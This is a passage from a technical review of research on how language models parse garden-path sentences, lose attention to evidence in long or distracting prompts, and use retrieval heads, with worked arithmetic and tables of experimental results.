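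However, a wrong answer may not come from a wrong parse. Amouyal and colleagues also reordered the sentences to remove the garden path, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". For plausible sentences like this one, the reordering made no statistically significant difference to human accuracy. Replacing "deer" with "child", which makes hunting implausible, made a much larger difference. People seem to infer that the man was hunting the deer because it makes sense, regardless of the grammar.

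Asking models to paraphrase a sentence gives a better view of how they parse it. When Amouyal and colleagues asked them to split each sentence into two, almost all models got over 90 percent of the reordered sentences right but did worse on the garden-path versions. The words mean the same thing in both versions, so the extra errors probably come from the misleading structure.

### An abandoned parse that affects later text

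Besides asking a model questions, one can test whether a parse has effects beyond the next word by letting the model continue writing. In a human experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, people who had just read a garden-path sentence were more likely to complete a fragment like "While the nurse washed" with an object, even though the sentence they had read turned out not to have one. They did so 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.1 percent when a comma had prevented the misreading.

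Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked for this effect in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The measure compares the probability of "washed the baby," with that of "washed, the baby". The words are the same, but only the first makes "the baby" an object. Missing commas and particular verbs could affect the result on their own, so Ding combined four versions of the preceding sentence:

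| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran... | While the man hunted, the deer ran... |
| Verb that cannot | While the man slept the deer ran... | While the man slept, the deer ran... |

Ding subtracted the bottom row from the top row in each column, then the second column's result from the first's. The remaining effect depends on both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions that invite the misreading. It was positive in all 22 models given this test. On average, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of an object in the next sentence. The effect was 76 percent as large as that of a sentence in which "the deer" really was the object.

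The misreading can persist because the causal mask prevents "ran" from changing the vector at "deer", and words in the next sentence can still attend to that vector. Ding tested this by replacing the vectors at "the deer", which removed almost all of the effect in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Ding used a probe and an intervention on the direction for grammatical role to trace the effect to information about the noun's role as an object. The vectors after "ran" did encode the corrected parse, and they also made a second garden-path sentence less surprising.

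Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that models use grammatical information a probe can read. It also makes Gemma's results on questions look less general. A parse may affect the output when a model continues a text in the same style, but matter less when the model answers yes or no.

Not all of the effect requires a parse, though. Ding also tried a passive version, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the grammar rules out "the deer" as the object of "hunted". Across models, the median effect was only 12 percent as large as the original, but it reached 45 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, so the words "hunted the deer" still affect that model.

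### Do models keep more parses alive than people do?

Garden-path sentences slow people down far more than language models predict. These predictions are usually based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset", in which someone fed the girl. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when "who was" removes the ambiguity. The ambiguity raises GPT-2's surprisal by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so the predicted delay is only about 8 milliseconds.

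One possible explanation is that models keep the correct parse alive while people drop it. Surprisal depends on an average over parses:

$$P(\text{word}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{word} \mid s)\, P(s)$$

where $s$ is a parse of the words so far. Suppose the wrong parse has a probability of 0.95 and gives "was" a probability of 0.0001, while the right one has a probability of 0.05 and gives "was" 0.1. Together they give "was" a probability of about 0.005, or 7.6 bits of surprisal. A reader who has dropped the right parse faces 13.3 bits.

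Researchers cannot control how many parses a transformer like GPT-2 keeps, because it doesn't represent them explicitly. Timkey and colleagues therefore trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which build parse trees as they predict words, and varied the number of parses each could keep from 1 to 1,000. They then converted the models' surprisal into predicted reading times and compared these with data from 2,000 people.

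Keeping fewer parses did make garden paths harder, and the effects were mostly largest with 2 to 10 parses. (With only one, the parses were so poor that the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences were about equally surprising.) But the predicted delays remained far too short, even when Timkey and colleagues removed every parse compatible with the correct reading. In the invented example, dropping the right parse adds 5.7 bits, or about 11 milliseconds, whereas a delay of 300 milliseconds would take 150 bits. Keeping more parses also gave better predictions for ordinary sentences, so no single limit suited both kinds of sentence.

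The number of parses therefore doesn't explain why people slow down so much more than models predict. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people also reanalyze the sentence, which surprisal doesn't capture. The experiment tested a different kind of network, so it doesn't show how many parses a transformer keeps.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) supports this idea with a measure of how much each new word changes the probabilities of different parse trees. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" involve similar changes in structure, although "table" is much more surprising. On garden-path sentences, the measure fits human reading times better than surprisal does. Zhou and colleagues calculated it with a model they had trained specifically to parse, so the result concerns how people read and does not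 show that ordinary language models revise a parse.

### Editing the parse

A direct test would be to edit the parse that a probe reads and see how the model's predictions change. At the end of "After the politician signed the bill", researchers would shift the running vector only along the directions the probe uses, until the probe reads "bill" as a subject instead of an object. If the model uses this parse, "was" should become more likely than a comma, while predictions that don't depend on the structure should stay much the same. An equally large shift along directions the probe doesn't use should have little effect.

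The same edit should then also affect later text. After the complete sentence, the model should be less likely to give "While the nurse washed" an object and more likely to answer "No" to "Did the politician sign the bill?" Testing all three in the same model would show whether Gemma's results on questions and Ding's on later text differ because of the task or because of the models and methods.

The test would have to cover many models and every layer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker, Qian and Levy tried something similar in 2021 and found that changing what a probe read could alter a model's behaviour in the expected direction, but not consistently across models or probes. If an edit reliably changed the next word but not the answer, that would mean the model uses the parse to write but not to answer questions. If the edit didn't change even the next word, while direct changes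 to the subject and object features still did, the probe would be at fault.

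## Does length or competing text draw attention off the relevant passage?

The relevant passage in a long prompt can lose attention weight because there are many other tokens, because some of them resemble it, or because it sits in an unfavourable position. Making a prompt longer usually changes all three, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

### The arithmetic of dilution and competition

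Suppose a head gives the evidence a score of $s$ and each of $N$ other tokens a score of 0. The evidence then gets a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + N}$$

The relevant token holds half the attention weight when its score exceeds that of each of $N$ other tokens by $s = \ln N$, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires a lead about 2.3 points larger to keep the same share.

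Competing text with the same score $s$ as the evidence adds another $e^s$ to the total. If the evidence had nearly all the weight before, its share falls to about half, whatever the length of the prompt. The table shows the effects of length and competition for evidence with a score of 10.

| Other tokens | Score needed for half the weight | Weight at a score of 10 | Weight with one equal rival |
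|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

At this score, one rival with an equal score takes as much attention weight as about 22,000 irrelevant tokens. Multiplying every score by the logarithm of the length, as Chiang and Cholak tried, widens the evidence's lead over irrelevant text but doesn't break a tie with a rival.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, every token's attention weight must fall towards zero as the prompt grows. The vectors in such a transformer stay within a bounded region, so the attention scores in every layer stay within fixed limits, as Hahn had assumed. The paper demonstrates this dilution with a single head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The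 head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights spread out as the sets grew.

The length at which this starts to matter, which the theorem doesn't give, depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two small Google models on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. At 5.69, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the weight. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, enough for one token to hold half the weight against 2.6 million others. Most heads therefore can't single out one token in a long document, but a few could if their highest score goes to the evidence rather than to an attention sink.

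### Neutral filler and contradictory statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate dilution from competition by changing the text around the evidence while keeping the evidence's position and the prompt's length fixed. The evidence was a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", placed at a random depth, and each prompt ended by asking for that code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was statements in the same format as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and tested some of them on prompts of up to 32,768 tokens.

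With neutral filler, four of the five models kept their accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00, three of them on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts of up to about 32,000. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. Competing filler cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21 on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu also measured how much the filler reduced the probability of the right code, expressing this loss as the natural logarithm of the reduction factor. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.004 with random numbers as filler, a drop in probability of about 0.4%. With competing statements, the median loss was 4.76, a drop by a factor of more than 100.

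Because the nouns in the filler were chosen at random, some of it gave a second code for the river. These contradictions caused nearly all the damage. The table compares the average loss in prompts with and without a contradiction, and shows how much of the variation in loss two measurements could explain. All figures are for prompts of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Loss without a contradiction | Loss with at least one | Variance explained by attention on the evidence (%) | Variance explained by log length (%) |
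|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58 | 5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45 | 8 |

Liu measured attention in the eight heads of each model that gave the evidence the most weight without filler. Their average weight on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 without filler to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until this weight dropped to about 0.35, about half its usual level, and then rose steeply. Over 126,473 trials, this weight predicted the loss far better than prompt length did.

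These results are good evidence that neutral text does little harm to a simple lookup. They are weaker evidence that competing text draws attention off the right passage, because a contradiction leaves the question without a right answer. If one statement gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, nothing in the prompt favours either, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. With $k$ contradictions, spreading the probability evenly over the $k+1$ codes produces a loss of $\ln(k+1)$. The table compares this with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

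| Contradictions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |

Around half of the measured loss would therefore occur even with perfect attention. Some of the rest may come from the model settling on one code, since a confident wrong guess adds more loss than splitting probability evenly between the codes. At 32,768 tokens, the average prompt contained about 50 contradictory codes.

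Statements about another noun test distraction more fairly because they resemble the evidence without contradicting it, as a clause on the landlord's notice period resembles one on the tenant's. Liu inserted up to five of these, and their number explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in loss. When there were no contradictions, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00. However, every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect thousands of similar statements would have if none contradicted the evidence.

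Liu measured the attention weight on the evidence but never changed it, so a shift in attention may accompany the wrong answer without causing it. In prompts without contradictions, where there was little loss to explain, the weight accounted for only 2 to 10 percent of the variation. The low figures for length are partly due to the design, because the longest prompts in each analysis were only four times as long as the shortest. All of these results come from small models on one artificial task.

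### Blank and hidden filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, with the information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percent.

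Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also masked the filler so that no head could attend to it, but numbered the positions as if it were there. The table shows accuracy without filler and how many percentage points two open models lost with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Loss | Mistral-7B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
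| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

The only change from the short prompt is the distance between the information and the question in the position encoding. The softmax still sums over the same tokens, so neither dilution nor competition can explain these losses.

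Liu repeated the masking experiment and found similar losses on multiple-choice questions, but objected that masking doesn't measure the effect of length. During training, a model sees other words between distant words, never thousands of empty positions. In Liu's lookup task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to about 0.5 when neutral filler was hidden but stayed at 0.96 or above when the same filler was visible. This is a strong objection, at least for lookups, because if length alone caused the loss, the visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

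Du and colleagues also tested visible filler made up only of spaces. They put it before the information, which stayed right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral with 30,000 spaces. Distance can't explain this drop, but long runs of spaces seem to lower accuracy by themselves. Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent on multiple-choice questions without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

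Liu's results don't account for the losses with ordinary essays. Liu tested visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions only up to 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt lookups. In the task of adding three listed variables, the other 47 also compete for attention because they have the same format, so added length might eliminate the three variables' already narrow lead over the others.

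Larger models mostly did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still made no errors when adding the variables. On the word problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. One Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, far more than it lost on any other task.

### Searching a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, studied much longer prompts and attributed the drop in accuracy to dilution. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 256 documents at a time, to read a collection of documents followed by a question and output the four-digit code of the document that answers it. On web-search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, the model chose correctly 95.8 percent of the time among 500 documents but only 0.2 percent among 10,000 (nearly a million tokens).

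They looked inside the model at layer 19, where it starts to settle on a code, and measured how much of the attention output came from the right document:

| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document's share of the output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The output as a whole shrank by only 36 percent, so content from other documents had replaced content from the right one. Position doesn't explain the change, because every document is equally far from the question. The model restarts its position count at each document and always places the question at the same position.

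Length, too, explains only part of the drop in attention to the right document. In the six heads that do most of the searching, the odds of a unit of attention going to that document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents would account for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the others. Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. Each document attends only to itself, so its keys are practically the same in any collection, and the question's query must have changed instead. By layer 19, the question has already averaged over many more documents, and this dilution may have made its query less specific. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

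Competition also increased with length. For each question, the researchers had picked 24 documents that looked relevant but weren't. The full collection contained all 24, while a random collection of 500 contained on average only about 0.25 of them per question. Liu cites a model by Ghaffari and colleagues in which even random text competes more strongly as it gets longer, because the highest score among $N$ random distractors rises with $N$. The evidence's lead therefore has to grow with $\sqrt{\log N}$.

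A comparison with an ordinary search system helps separate the effects of length and competing text. The search system scores each document on its own instead of dividing a softmax total among them, so adding documents doesn't dilute the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the search system, the language model and three modified versions of the model.

| | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
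|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| With a learned attention sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| With scores multiplied by $\log N$ | 95.5 | about 17 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| With a shortlist of 256 documents | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary search system | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

On MS MARCO, the search system also fell to 20.2 percent, so lookalike documents could account for most of the language model's decline. On HotpotQA, a set of encyclopedia questions, the search system still got 79.5 percent right while the language model got almost none, so nearly all of the language model's decline there must come from how it handles a large collection.

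The softmax tests support this reading. Here $N$ is the number of documents and $c$ is a learned multiplier that starts at 0.43. If the right document scores $\Delta$ above a typical other one before scaling, multiplying every score by $c \log N$ gives it a weight of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{1 - c\Delta}}$$

which doesn't shrink with $N$ as long as $c\Delta$ is greater than 1. At the starting value of $c$, that takes a lead of 2.3 points. This change recovered much of the lost accuracy. The learned sink recovered very little, because a constant added to the softmax total can't keep up with a total that grows with $N$.

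With 10,000 documents, scaling raised the right document's weight from 0.002 to only 0.019, but even this small increase may explain why accuracy improved to 17 percent. The unmodified model had nearly the same weight, 0.018, with 5,000 documents, and its accuracy was 18.8 percent. Similar weights went with similar accuracy despite a twofold difference in length. This fits Liu's finding that attention on the evidence predicts failure better than length does. It is also somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the softmax instead of only observing it. But they retrained the model each time, so other parts of it may have changed too.

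Gollapudi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second small model. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash without training it for the task, and its accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent. They take this as evidence that the collapse is general. But the ordinary search system's accuracy fell almost as much on the same questions, so the lookalike documents may explain most of Gemini's drop.

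### Evidence in the middle of a prompt

The position of the evidence can matter even when the length and the other text stay the same. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, a 2024 study in which Nelson Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the filler experiment) found that models used information best at the beginning or end of a long prompt and worst in the middle. This pattern is known as "lost in the middle".

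One explanation is that the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the prompt than later ones, because the first token can influence every later position and each of those can pass its content on. The last token has a different advantage, which middle tokens also lack: much of its own vector carries over from layer to layer.

A small example shows the effect. Take four tokens and two layers, let every position attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and let each layer mix the old vector and the new average in equal parts. The final vector at the last position then contains these shares of the four tokens:

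| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The shares form a U even though the tokens have no content and the model has no position encoding. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general form of this curve and concluded that transformers favour the two ends of the input before any training. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added position encoding to a similar analysis. They found that the mask, the preserved vectors and the position encoding have competing effects, which often combine to produce a U-shaped curve.

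Such a starting bias needn't survive training. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that in small trained models the causal mask did favour early positions, but the U-shape didn't appear when the training data had no position bias. Chowdhury also leaves open the possibility that training can overcome the bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that, on prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the Hunyuan-A13B base model did worst when the evidence lay 30 to 80 percent of the way through. Further training on long texts greatly reduced the problem.

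Position also matters more to some heads than to others. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a model with rotary encoding on two kinds of puzzle. The model had to move back a given number of places in one, and find the earlier pair indicated by a letter in the other. Both took up to four such steps, but the model could solve the letter puzzle, which depends on content, on much longer inputs than the number puzzle. The same difference appeared in larger pretrained models. Answering a question about a contract mostly requires matching content, so longer inputs should affect it less than a task that depends on counting places.

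Whether models still miss evidence in the middle of a long prompt depends on the task. *Facts as First Class Objects* found no such effect when Claude had to look up facts about drugs that each had a unique description, even with its context window 97.5 percent full. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether models adapt to a user's history, and accuracy often dropped when the evidence was neither very recent nor very old. Very old evidence may have been easier to use because later parts of the history probably repeated it. A middle position therefore seems to reduce accuracy more when the evidence is harder to recognise, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

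### Long and distracting prompts in 2026

The strongest models now handle some very long prompts full of close rivals almost perfectly. One test, MRCR v2, has built-in competition. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) explains that it shows a model a long conversation in which the user makes an identical request several times, then asks the model to reproduce one particular reply. With eight requests, there are seven rivals that the wording of the request can't rule out, so the model also has to keep track of their order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these scores for the eight-request version:

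| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

At the greater length, the older model dropped nearly 18 points and the newer model less than 4, so neither length nor competing text of this kind is a fixed barrier at half a million tokens.

Performance still falls in longer prompts when a model has to combine many lookups. In GraphWalks, a prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model has to follow them outwards from a starting point. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as quoted by the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On a simpler version that asks only for a point's direct parents, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It could evidently find single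 links at that length, so its lower score on the full task probably comes from errors that build up over many steps.

Irrelevant text can also affect answers to individual questions with little change in the average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of them, but some questions became harder and others easier. On each model's worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for chance. The questions that became harder were almost completely different from one model to the next.

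Dilution explains this poorly, because ten made-up tokens were enough to change some answers, and for GPT-5.5 the damage on the worst-affected questions stopped growing at about 100 tokens. For GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark disturbed individual results more than random webpages or made-up words did, perhaps because they look most like the task. These prompts contained no evidence to find, so the results show how easily other text disturbs an answer, not whether a model can locate a passage. The models also used little or no reasoning in the main tests. Allowing GPT-5.4 a small amount of reasoning removed much of the instability, but results on some questions were still much worse.

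### Varying one cause at a time

An experiment could separate the causes by varying each one independently in a question with a single right answer. The prompt might be a contract with one clause on the tenant's notice period. Researchers would add neutral text, add clauses about the notice periods of landlords, guarantors and subtenants, or move the tenant's clause. None of the added clauses would contradict the right one, which avoids the problem in Liu's design. If dilution is the cause, neutral text should lower accuracy and multiplying the attention scores by $\log N$ should restore it. If competition is the cause, a few similar clauses should lower accuracy at any length, and scaling should help little when their scores are close to that of the tenant's clause. If position is the cause, moving the tenant's clause should be enough to lower accuracy.

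The experiment would also have to change the attention weight itself. In a long prompt that produces a wrong answer, researchers could raise the scores of the tenant's clause until it has the same weight as in a short prompt. In a short prompt that produces a right answer, they could lower the weight to its level in the long one. If the answers change with the weight in both directions, the loss of attention causes the errors. If the answer is still wrong after the weight is restored, the model must be failing after attention reaches the right clause.

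## Do models fail to find the relevant text, or find it and not use it?

A model asked how much notice a tenant must give may answer with the landlord's notice period, even though the contract in its prompt states both. The cause may be misplaced attention, meaning the heads that should have attended to the tenant's clause attended to something else. Or it may be unused evidence, meaning heads did attend to the tenant's clause, but the information they copied from it did not determine the answer.

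If a model answers wrongly because its attention is misplaced, it should give the evidence less attention weight than when it answers correctly, and restoring that weight should correct the answer. If the model finds the evidence but doesn't use it, the weight should be about the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and restoring it should change nothing.

To test whether a model failed to find the relevant text, studies need to compare the attention weight that text gets on wrong answers with the weight it gets on right ones. Many studies instead report that on wrong answers the evidence still gets more weight than other text, which is a weaker finding. Suppose the tenant's clause makes up 1 percent of the contract and gets 10 percent of the weight when the model answers correctly but 4 percent when it errs. On wrong answers, the clause's tokens still get four times the average weight,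 but less than half the weight they get on right answers.

### What wrong answers alone can show

Some evidence comes from models' behaviour rather than their attention. Du and colleagues found that a model could recite a problem from a long prompt and still fail to solve it, and concluded that finding the relevant text is not enough. Recitation shows that attention heads can find the text when the model is asked to repeat it, but they may weight it differently when the model is working out an answer.

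Small models also make errors when they are given the correct passage directly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted 2,588 such errors by type. Depending on the model, 61 to 100 percent of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which suggests that the models ignored it. But word overlap can't show whether any attention head attended to the passage.

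Assistants with a long-term memory often use a separate search engine to pick out past conversations for the model to read. Of the 300 test questions in *MemTrace* (2026), the search engine missed the right conversation in only 21, and the system answered 59 correctly. In the other 220, the search engine returned the right conversation but the answer was still wrong. Many hard questions became answerable when the researchers supplied the exact evidence, so returning the right conversation did not ensure that the system found the relevant lines in it. By contrast, for questions that draw on several documents, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found errors consistent with a search engine missing some of the documents. Neither study measured attention, so evidence about it has to come from studies of attention heads.

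### Heads that copy the answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch a passage from a long prompt. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In their definition, a head copies a token if it gives its largest weight to a token in the hidden sentence and the model writes that same token next. The head's retrieval score is

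$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests for each model. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads, and these made up only about 3 to 6 percent of the heads in every model. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads never copied anything. Switching off the 50 top-scoring heads lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads did much less damage. Switching off top-scoring heads also lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1 percent on questions about recent news articles.

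When only the strongest heads were turned off, the models recovered part of the hidden sentence but left out details. They made up answers when more heads were turned off. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model with heads turned off fluently recommended going to the beach.

This shows that models need these heads to find text, but not that misplaced attention causes an intact model's errors. Wu and colleagues therefore examined errors made with every head on and found two patterns consistent with misplaced attention. When the model extracted irrelevant text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the prompt. When it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

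The retrieval score can't show whether a head found the right sentence, because a head scores only if the model writes the token it attends to. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score of every head, even one that attended to the right sentence throughout. The shift in attention to the first token may be a result of the error rather than its cause. Once a model has started to write about the beach, the hidden sentence no longer contains a matching word, so a copying head has nothing to copy. The attention weights just before the first wrong word would be better evidence than an average over the whole answer.

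### Heads that match a question to its evidence

A copying score also misses heads that help a model to paraphrase. If the clause requires ninety days' notice and the model answers "three months", no head has copied anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by how much weight the question's tokens give to the evidence, whatever the model goes on to write:

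$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\, \sum_{e \in E} A_h(t \to e)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $E$ is the set of tokens in the evidence, and $A_h(t \to e)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to evidence token $e$ from question token $t$. The question comes after the documents, so the causal mask lets its tokens attend to them. The table shows an invented example with a three-word question.

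| Question word | Weight on tenant's clause | Weight on landlord's clause | Weight on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenant | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| notice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| period | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The head's score is 0.30, the average of the second column. Only the word "tenant" distinguishes the two clauses, so the score has to average over the whole question.

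Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to pick the 32 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 percent of the model's heads. When they switched those heads off, the model failed the hidden-sentence test almost completely, even though they had chosen the heads on a different task. Switching off the 32 best copying heads did much less damage. Only eight heads were on both lists, so the heads that matter most for finding evidence are mostly not the ones that most often copy it word for word.

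The same heads can also be used to search a text, by ranking passages according to the attention they receive. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a task where models judge whether a claim about a book is true. They used each model's heads to select five chapters, then had the model judge the claim from those chapters alone.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant chapters among the five picked | 94.6% | 98.2% |
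| Claims judged correctly | 24.4% | 74.1% |

The small model's heads found nearly as many of the relevant chapters, but the model used them far less well. A failure to find the evidence is therefore very unlikely to be what held it back. However, the model may be too weak to reason about a book, which is different from not using the text its heads found. The researchers also chose these heads for their ability to find evidence, and other heads may have more influence on the model's output.

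### Different heads for each word

Both scores average over many examples, so each produces a fixed list of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead records which heads are copying at each step while a model reproduces a random string of characters hidden in a long text. The overlap in the table is the number of heads active at both of two consecutive steps, divided by the number active at one or both of them.

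| Model | Heads active per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |

To test whether the changing set of active heads matters, they ran each step twice. They used the first run to identify the active heads, discarded the token it produced, then repeated the step with those heads switched off. Switching off 20 active heads per step reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 100 percent to zero. Some of the usual retrieval heads became active in their place, but the answers were still wrong. Switching off the same number of heads from a fixed list reduced accuracy much less.

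The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the researchers chose the changing set knowing which token the model was about to write. But they found the same pattern on HotpotQA, where answers are rarely copied text. There they scored each head by the share of its attention on the supporting facts, leaving out sinks and nearby words.

This complicates any test of the two diagnoses. Attention weight on the evidence, averaged over all heads or over a fixed list, could be high even when the few heads needed for one word of the answer were attending elsewhere. The average could also be low even when those heads were attending to the evidence.

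### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

A distractor can also affect an answer even when the heads find the relevant text. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe "contextual entrainment", in which a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. Unlike the copying done by induction heads, entrainment doesn't need a repeated word as a cue.

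Niu and colleagues put a short text before a question and measured how the text changed the probability of one of its tokens. Each text in the table could precede "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

| Type of text | Example | Token measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random word | Promotion | Promotion |
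| False statement | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

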